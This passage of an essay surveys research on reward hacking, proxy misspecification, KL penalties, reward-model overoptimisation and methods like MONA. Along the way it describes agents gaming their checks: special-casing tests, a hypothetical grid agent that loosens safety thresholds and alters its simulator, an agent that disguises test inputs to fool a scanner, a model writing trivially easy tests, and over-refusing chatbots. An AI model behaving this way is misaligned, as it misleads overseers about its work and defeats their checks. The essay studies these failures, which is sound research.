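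Their first remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy matches the person's utility when those attributes are fixed, any increase in the proxy is an equal increase in utility. In the table's example, utility would stay at 16, because users have no spare attention and revenue and engagement are already balanced. Compared with full optimisation, this constraint has a tax of +12.1 on the proxy and −1.9 on utility. A looser limit would have raised utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover how much utility the robot will generate. They also expect the remedy to be hard to build, because the set of attributes to protect is presumably large and unknown.

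Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by letting the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. At each step, the person picks the attribute that would benefit most from a little more of the resource and the one that would suffer least from a little less, and freezes the rest. From the starting point in the table, the robot could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which brings utility to 18. Trading well-being for engagement then brings it to 20. They prove that this procedure reaches the best possible state when the utility and resource functions are smooth and have suitable curvature, but the person must know how much each attribute matters at every step.

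### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

Developers wouldn't need these constraints if they could write a proxy that was incomplete but harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) < J_{\text{goal}}(\pi')$$

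If no such pair exists, improving the proxy reward can never reduce the goal reward, and the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Small changes in value can also matter. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy becomes hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, which is now worth more to the owner.

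These cases are safe only if the robot makes definite choices. If it can choose at random, the proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, earns 0.6 on both the proxy and the goal. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.5 earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the goal.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. When the robot can choose any randomized policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the goal does or give every policy the same score. They give a simpler argument for robots that can pick a course at random and stick to it. Suppose the proxy and the goal never rank two policies in opposite orders, and the robot follows the best policy with probability q and the worst otherwise. As q goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily, so the mixtures form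 a scale. Any other policy matches one point on the scale by its proxy reward and one by its goal reward. If those points differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy on one reward and worse on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So the points are the same for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

The theorem also applies when developers consider only policies that are close to the best proxy score or nearly deterministic. It doesn't apply to finite sets of policies, where Skalse and colleagues reported that an interesting unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this exception, which holds only if the policies don't all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. Along a single line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so a proxy can't partly agree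 with the intended reward.

Under full optimisation, some constraint can improve performance on the goal exactly when the policy that the optimiser chooses is not already the best one for the goal. A hackable proxy isn't enough to guarantee this. In the earlier example, the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy is hackable, but a robot with enough time will clean all three rooms, which is also what the owner most wants, so no constraint can help. If the robot only has time for either the attic and bedroom or the kitchen alone, it will choose the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together. A rule that sends it to the kitchen instead raises the value to 3.

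Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is giving a low reward to some complex behaviour of great real value. Their example is a robot that would have to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts reward hacking only if fully optimising the proxy leaves the system worse on the goal than a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues concluded that developers must prevent reward hacking by limiting either the available policies or the optimisation, unless they stop relying on reward optimisation. In the three-response example, the ban limits the policies and the KL penalty limits the optimisation.

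### The geometry of stopping early

Limiting optimisation requires a rule for when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used geometry to derive one. They plotted each policy as a point according to how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The available policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward is represented by the direction in which its value rises fastest. The wider the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's, the more the two disagree.

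Suppose someone crosses a room trying to increase a proxy reward, which rises by 1 for each metre they move north. The intended goal rises fastest, by 1 per metre, in a direction 60° west of north, so each metre north adds 0.5 to it. Eventually the walker meets a wall that runs north-east and can only keep moving north by following it. Each metre along the wall adds 0.71 to the proxy reward but takes 0.26 from the goal. The goal therefore rises until the walker reaches the wall and then falls, even though the proxy reward still rises fastest to the north.

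The developer usually doesn't know the goal's direction but may be able to put an upper limit θ on its angle from the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. Below that threshold, the movement is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, so it is more than 90° away from some goal within θ of the proxy and would make that goal worse. If θ is 60°, the threshold is 0.87 of the greatest rate, which corresponds to a movement 30° away from north. The wall runs 45° away from north, so moving along it gains only 0.71 of the greatest rate, and the walker stops on reaching it.

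This protects the goal, but it can also prevent progress toward it. If the goal had pointed 60° *east* of north, following the wall would have added 0.97 to it per metre, but the rule stops in both cases because it can't distinguish them.

The team tested this on small artificial environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued in 19.3% of cases. In the other cases, stopping early couldn't have improved the true reward. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

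The 19.3% figure comes from these environments and randomly drawn rewards, and a language model's reward could fail more or less often. The performance lost by stopping is harder to dismiss. A constraint mathematically guaranteed to prevent overoptimisation can still lower performance on the goal, because it must work for every goal the developer considers possible. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than θ.

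### Teachers, contractors and phone calls

Economists studied a similar problem in employment long before this work on AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the narrow skills the tests measured. The article mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her students test answers in 1989 to improve her performance rating, much as a coding agent might special-case its tests.

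Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best response is sometimes to remove the incentive altogether. They considered a building contractor hired by a homeowner who can measure punctuality but not care and attention to detail, which nobody can measure. They assumed that the job is worthless without some care, and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. Any bonus for punctuality would then draw all of the contractor's effort away from care, so the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Leaving out the bonus, like applying a heavy KL penalty, sacrifices some measured performance to avoid damaging something else.

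They also found that an employer can encourage work either by rewarding it or by removing the activities that compete with it, so "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives". In their model, the competing activities are the employee's private business, such as personal phone calls. The employer can ban an activity but can't easily limit its extent. For example, a ban on personal calls is easier to enforce than a cap of 2% of working hours.

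Suppose t hours of personal calls are worth 16t − 2t² to an employee, and each hour of calls displaces an hour of work worth 10 to the firm. With a commission of 8 per hour worked, the employee makes two hours of calls. The firm should allow them because they are worth 24 and displace work worth 20. On a fixed wage, the employee makes four hours of calls, which are worth 32 but displace work worth 40, so a ban is better. Restrictions are therefore most useful when pay is poorly tied to performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why a salesperson on commission often has more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage.

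*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their theory to AI agents, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws the same connection. The parallel is imperfect, because special-casing inflates a test score, while private phone calls don't inflate the firm's measure of performance. But the subset theorem has a counterpart here, since the employee maximises their total benefit, counting pay, calls and effort, and a ban on calls can't raise that total while the pay scheme stays fixed. Under the ban, with a fixed wage, the employee loses calls worth 32 and the firm gains work worth 40. The firm could then raise the wage by 36, leaving both better off than without the ban.

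## When does the gain shrink, vanish or reverse?

A constraint has nothing to fix if no available policy scores well on the proxy but serves the intended goal badly. If such policies exist, the constraint may fail to exclude them, or it may exclude good policies too.

### An accurate proxy

If the proxy reward equals the intended goal for every policy the optimiser can reach, the subset theorem applies to the goal itself, so no constraint can have a negative tax on the goal at the optimum.

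A nearly accurate proxy leaves a little room. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than δ for any available policy. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest proxy reward and π* the best policy for the goal. Then

$$J_{\text{goal}}(\hat\pi) \ge J_{\text{proxy}}(\hat\pi) - \delta \ge J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi^*) - \delta \ge J_{\text{goal}}(\pi^*) - 2\delta$$

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest proxy reward, and the other two hold because the proxy is accurate to within δ. A constraint can therefore add at most 2δ to performance on the goal. In the example of the hundred programs, if the visible tests' count of working programs were never off by more than two, a rule against special-casing could add at most four working programs.

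Some proxy errors are harmless even when they are large. If the proxy underestimates a bad policy, the optimiser is less likely to select it. If the proxy never overestimates any policy, full optimisation loses at most the amount by which the proxy underestimates the best policy.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one fine-tuned to give cautious scores, training policies on each with and without a KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model, the penalty led to a much better policy, so its tax was negative. With the cautious one, the policy trained without the penalty did better, so the tax was positive.

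### Good options lost with the bad ones

A chatbot *over-refuses* when it turns down harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 harmless ones. If the chatbot would have answered every harmless request well, the filter loses 49 useful answers, a tax of +49 on the task goal. The whole goal improves only if the harm from an average dangerous answer outweighs the value of about 2.7 useful ones (49 ÷ 18).

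The result also depends on how common dangerous requests are. With the same error rates but only 2 dangerous requests in 1,000, the filter would block about 50 harmless requests and 1.8 dangerous ones, which would raise the break-even point to about 28 useful answers.

A limit on drift can exclude good options less visibly, because nobody sees the answers that the model would have learned to give. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much a limit can cost. They assumed that the true reward of the available responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the base policy chooses without regard to it. If a policy's KL divergence from the base policy is at most K, its gain in average true reward is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t gives

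$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

This ceiling applies even if the reward model is perfect. At K = 0.5, the model can improve by at most one standard deviation, and an improvement of three standard deviations requires a K of at least 4.5. A developer with an excellent reward model who sets a tight drift limit gives up performance on the goal for very little protection.

### Obeying the letter of a constraint

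A developer has to enforce a constraint with some test, filter or written rule, which can be as flawed as the proxy. If disguising a forbidden behaviour loses less reward than giving it up, the highest-scoring policy will disguise it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes. The grid has fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

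When an agent evades a constraint, the constraint can also reduce performance without bringing any benefit. In the example of the hundred programs, suppose the developer enforces the rule with a scanner that looks for test inputs written out in the code. The agent scrambles the inputs so that the scanner misses them, and the extra effort makes it fail two tasks it would otherwise have done properly. Visible passes fall from 95 to 93 and working programs from 55 to 53, for a tax of +2 on both measures. The rule that worked in the original example lowered the training score by 25, so a developer watching only that score might mistake the smaller drop for a better result.

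### Heavy-tailed errors

Lambert describes KL distance from a reference policy as the most popular way to restrain reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are one example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

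Suppose the base policy's proxy reward exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³, so its average is 1.5. Each row below describes a policy that produces rewards above some threshold more often than the base policy does, and otherwise behaves the same way.

| Threshold | Chance under base policy | Chance under new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
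| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The proxy reward rises by about 15 each time, while the divergence falls towards zero. Responses above a threshold ten times higher have ten times the reward, so producing them a tenth as often gives the same rise. They are also much rarer under the base policy, but the divergence grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. With an exponential tail, where the reward exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 12.2.

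Kwa and colleagues modeled the proxy reward as the true value V plus an error X. They showed that a policy that barely diverges from the base policy can barely change the average of a light-tailed quantity. So if V is light-tailed and X is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while V stays at the base policy's level. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The developer would see a very high reward and little divergence, even though users would get nothing better than the base model.

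The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think drift and reward are more likely to both keep growing under the standard penalty, which could let the true value grow too. They worry more about a fixed cap on drift. They argue that once the reward is very large, a policy can raise it further without extra drift by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

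Light-tailed errors can lead to the opposite result. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^{(V+X)/λ}, which splits into a factor for the goal V and a factor for the error X. If V and X are independent, the factor for X has no effect on V, so training improves V exactly as much as an accurate reward would. Weakening the penalty then never lowers V, so strengthening it never has a negative tax on the goal.

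Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality but errs only on ordinary answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. With this proxy, a score of 6 or more is over a million times more likely to come from an ordinary answer with a lucky error than from an outstanding answer. As selection gets stronger, the average value of the chosen answers levels off instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1 for the bell curves they specify.) They suspect that similar dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimisation.

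"Catastrophic Goodhart" also tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly bell-shaped, though one set was ambiguous. The paper then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03, with a divergence of 13.35. Catastrophic Goodhart was therefore not a practical problem for those models in 2024, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

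One remedy is to base the penalty on Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this keeps the proxy reward from growing without limit at a fixed budget, though the proof doesn't cover tails as heavy as the 1/x³ tail in the table. Developers can also cap the reward, but a cap can undermine the intended goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss if its reward were the same for all large losses.

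### Stronger optimisers and a fixed proxy

More capable systems can reach more policies, including more that exploit the proxy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this with nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly.

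In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slightly slowed the traffic behind them. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the cars on the ramp made no progress.

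A cap on network size would have had a negative tax, measured on the true reward, for those five proxies and no benefit for the other four. One of those four, in Riverraid, rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew further, so they scored more. The result can also depend on how the agent becomes stronger. For another Riverraid proxy, larger networks did no harm, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

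Most of the proxies that failed were positively correlated with the true reward, even in the trained agents' behaviour. Pan and colleagues found no reward hacking where the correlation was very high, but a fairly high correlation wasn't enough to prevent it. Because the falls are abrupt, a tax measured on a small system may not predict the tax on a larger one. For example, a constraint against stopping on the ramp would seem pointless in a system below the threshold.

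These were small networks in simulators, and Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed. Five out of nine therefore isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. One of the five is debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, which was the proxy, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money, but a richer patient might prefer the larger network.

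They suggested detecting bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, but on at least one of five tasks, each of their detectors did only slightly better than chance or worse than chance. They also warned that training an agent to satisfy a detector would push it to exploit the detector's flaws.

### How much a safe proxy would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* takes the argument to its limit, an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises a proxy fixed in advance. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning that it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them. The paper asks how much information about the designer's preferences such a proxy must contain to be safe. Its answer is a lower bound:

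$$\text{bits needed} \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D_{KL}(s \,\|\, q)$$

Here s is the lowest acceptable performance and q is roughly the performance of an agent that optimises an arbitrary objective. The divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities s and q. The highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, is p. This probability matters because a proxy that identifies only one good outcome is useless if that outcome is unattainable, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

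With s = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. If p is one in a trillion, the bound is half a terabyte. According to the paper, the numbers are likely to be far larger in practice, because an outcome for a coding agent is an entire future of prompts, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of them.

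The argument depends heavily on how far preferences generalise. The main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the designer learns nothing about one blackout from knowing that another is bad. The paper extends the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argues that the bound may not shrink, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But the extension still rules out any inference from one group to another. Reward models are useful because they make such inferences, and if they do so reliably, the designer may need much less information.

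Under the paper's assumptions, some constraint on the agent would have a large negative tax when measured against the goal. The paper proves that, however tightly the proxy's information is limited, some proxy within that limit and some strength of KL penalty let the agent do better than it could with no information. It calls this "Goldilocks' Law", because too much optimisation is catastrophic and too little achieves nothing. The theorem doesn't specify the right strength.

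### Means treated as ends

A small flaw in the proxy can cause total failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied proxies that reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In their three-state example, the agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state worth −1, where it can stay or move on to a final state worth a large reward M. After the final state, it returns to the common state.

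Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +5 instead of −1. On the proxy, completing the cycle earns 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that optimises the proxy stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. The same happens whenever the proxy reward for the intermediate state is above about 0.99, roughly 1% of the final reward.

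A rule against staying in the intermediate state would lower the proxy reward from 5 to 1.03 and raise the true reward from −1 to 0.97. The alignment tax would be +3.97 measured by the proxy reward and −1.97 measured by the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in the game Montezuma's Revenge that had to use a ladder to reach a key. Trained on a learned reward, it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion for short periods before attempting longer ones, and a cured patient stops needing therapy. A reward that values each short success could lead the therapist to repeat easy exercises and never cure anyone.

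People's choices can easily produce this flaw, because someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps by where they lead, a standard reward-learning method treats the anticipated future reward as immediate, even with unlimited data. They acknowledge that their theorem on slight errors covers only the three-state example, and that their definition of the flaw is probably too strict for real systems.

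### What more comparisons can fix

More data does help when the errors in people's comparisons are random. Aouad and colleagues asked how much drift a developer should allow when the reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their model, the gain in true reward from any policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is now the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The drift budget K sets one ceiling and the data sets the other. Raising K above roughly log(pM) can't increase the greatest possible gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to find better responses. The best budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

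One study tested how the gain grows with data, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward, the stand-in for what people want. This model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, as proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used the proxies to select answers at many selection strengths, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

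For the smallest proxy, trained on error-free comparisons, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) curve explained 97.0% to 98.9% with the larger proxies, and still about 95% to 96% when random noise reversed a third of the comparisons. For the smallest proxy, however, a curve based on log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root form.

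The ceiling rises very slowly with more data. If p is ignored, the formula predicts that increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only 40%. The best budget rises by about 6.2, the natural logarithm of 500. In best-of-N sampling, K is close to log N − 1 for large N, so the number of answers worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

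The rule for setting K comes from the theory; the team fitted only the peak reward against M. The theory also doesn't explain why going over budget would be harmful. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's true reward given the data. Its errors average out even after selection, so extra optimisation neither helps nor hurts. Real reward models have no such guarantee, so for them the budget limits harm as well as wasted effort. Aouad and colleagues leave human comparisons and actual policy training to future work.

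### Systems beyond human level

Restraint becomes more valuable if optimisation outpaces feedback, and less valuable if feedback keeps up. If a system's search widens a thousandfold and its developers collect a thousand times as many comparisons, then under the formula the drift budget can grow to match. If the number of comparisons stays the same, the wider search adds no benefit that the data can support, and it reaches more policies that exploit the proxy.

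The case for expecting this to get worse beyond human level rests partly on two extrapolations. The first is from Pan and colleagues' small simulated agents to far more capable systems that learn from human feedback. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves the extreme case, but only if preferences hardly generalise. The second is that people judging superhuman work will make systematic mistakes, which more comparisons would not remove. Aouad and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because a 70-billion-parameter model judged the answers of a 4-billion-parameter one, and its judgments were correct by definition. A person evaluating a superhuman system would be less capable than the system and could misjudge its work.

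Restraint would also sacrifice more benefit at that level. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* says the promise of superintelligence lies in its ability to do what people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. If the base policy would propose a successful treatment once in a billion attempts, a policy that always proposed it would have a KL divergence of about 20.7 from the base policy. A KL budget of 5 would keep the chance of proposing it below about one in three, even with a perfect reward model.

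The developer might avoid some of this loss by correcting the proxy as the system acts and asks questions, instead of choosing a final one in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proposes this as a way to reduce risk without sacrificing capability. However, its theorems assume a fixed proxy, and it does not establish when continual correction would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

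## What did experiments that scored both objectives find?

In most of these experiments, systems trained under a constraint did much better on the intended goal than systems trained without one. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because training without the constraint often left a system worse than it was before training. A constrained system can therefore have a large negative tax and still be no better than the base policy or an unconstrained run that the developer stopped at the right time.

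### A score that the agent never sees

To measure this, an experiment must train a system on one reward and score it on another. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of small environments built for this purpose. An agent moves around a grid of at most ten by ten cells and collects a visible reward, while a hidden *performance function* scores what the designers wanted.

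In the boat race, for example, the agent should sail clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, but it can earn just as many by stepping back and forth on one tile. The performance function measures progress around the track, so this trick scores about zero. In another grid, the agent can take a short route across a tile where it loses 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, as one is in half of the episodes. The performance function deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present.

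The boat race's hidden score measures the task goal, since it counts only progress. The supervisor grid's hidden score is closer to the whole goal because it counts both useful work and harm. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing can get a lower score of this kind than one that reaches its target unsafely. A safety measure that stopped the agent from acting would therefore count as a loss.

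Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden score wherever the two differed. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm had a way to deal with the problem. They didn't compare agents with and without a safety measure, so they didn't measure an alignment tax. Other researchers have kept the design. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), for instance, uses five of these grids and never tells the agent about the hidden reward.

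### Gold reward curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied the same idea to language models. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

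The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell as optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The base policy scores zero. Broadly, α measures how quickly the gold reward improves at first, and β measures how quickly further optimisation erodes the improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

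The formulas also show when a system becomes worse than the base policy the developer started with. With best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^{α/β − 1} and returns to the base level at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Between the peak and this point, further optimisation lowers the gold reward, but the system still scores higher than the base policy.

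Better proxies postponed the decline. Larger reward models had a lower β, and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad and colleagues later fitted a curve to how the peak grows with data. A larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner, although Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger networks often exploited their proxies more.

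One of their examples shows how much the baseline matters. They asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water, and the proxy selected these answers:

| Answers to choose from | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Suppose a developer limits the search to 10 answers. Compared with a search through 100, the limit has a tax of +0.66 on the proxy and −0.82 on the gold reward. Compared with a search through 30,000, the tax on the gold reward is +0.07. Results for a single question are erratic. The average over many questions follows a smooth curve, but a tax measured from that curve would still depend on how many answers the unconstrained search had covered.

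### A KL penalty that only stopped training early

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, heavier penalties made the policy settle closer to the base policy, but the gold reward at any given distance was the same as in an unpenalised run. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

At the same distance, the proxy reward was higher with the penalty than without it, while the gold reward was the same. The penalty therefore had a negative tax on the proxy and zero tax on the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. A penalty would improve the gold reward for a developer who let an unpenalised run continue well past its peak gold reward, but a developer who stopped at that peak would gain nothing from it.

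This is evidence against the assumption that any restraint on optimising a flawed proxy will help. It is consistent with the covariance formula, which compares the exact optima for different penalties, not the policies that an unpenalised run passes through.

Gao and colleagues tested the penalties with only one policy size and one proxy size, and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Even the runs without an explicit KL penalty were restrained, because the learning algorithm, PPO, limits how much the policy changes in each update. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers didn't know why.

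Their results also show that a drift limit chosen for one method may be wrong for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a given gold reward, and more before it overoptimised. When the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

A more selective approach is to limit each part of the reward separately. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied systems trained on several reward models at once. They held each reward model's score at the point where it stopped tracking quality, so training could continue to improve the other scores. To find those points, though, a developer must measure quality directly, at least for a while.

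Developers can also replace the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times over the distance d, instead of optimising one reward model throughout. Under their formula, the final gold reward rises by βd log k, so four rounds would add about 1.4βd. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds. If it is right, the benefit is greatest where β is large, which is also where optimising a fixed proxy does the most harm.

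### Training that looks only one step ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits how far ahead a policy is trained to optimize, rather than how far it drifts. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one to earn an undeserved reward.

In their coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English and wrote test cases, then a program. Another model rated the test cases for correctness but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of these tests it passed, so Gemini could earn a high reward by writing tests that were correct but trivially easy. The team scored the programs on high-quality tests that weren't used in training.

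Ordinary reinforcement learning judges each action by all the reward that follows it. MONA, which stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", counts only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

$$\text{Ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The approval a_t is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

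Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the model's program will pass all the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. With no discounting, ordinary training gives easy tests a total reward of 1.9 and thorough tests 1.6, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, both earn 0.9, so training doesn't favour either.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on the separate tests. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same ratings and test results, and the team ran each ten times, so the difference came from how the training used that information. MONA had a positive tax on the proxy, which Farquhar and colleagues say is true more or less by definition, because only ordinary training maximises the total reward. Its tax on the task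 goal was negative, even without counting any harm avoided.

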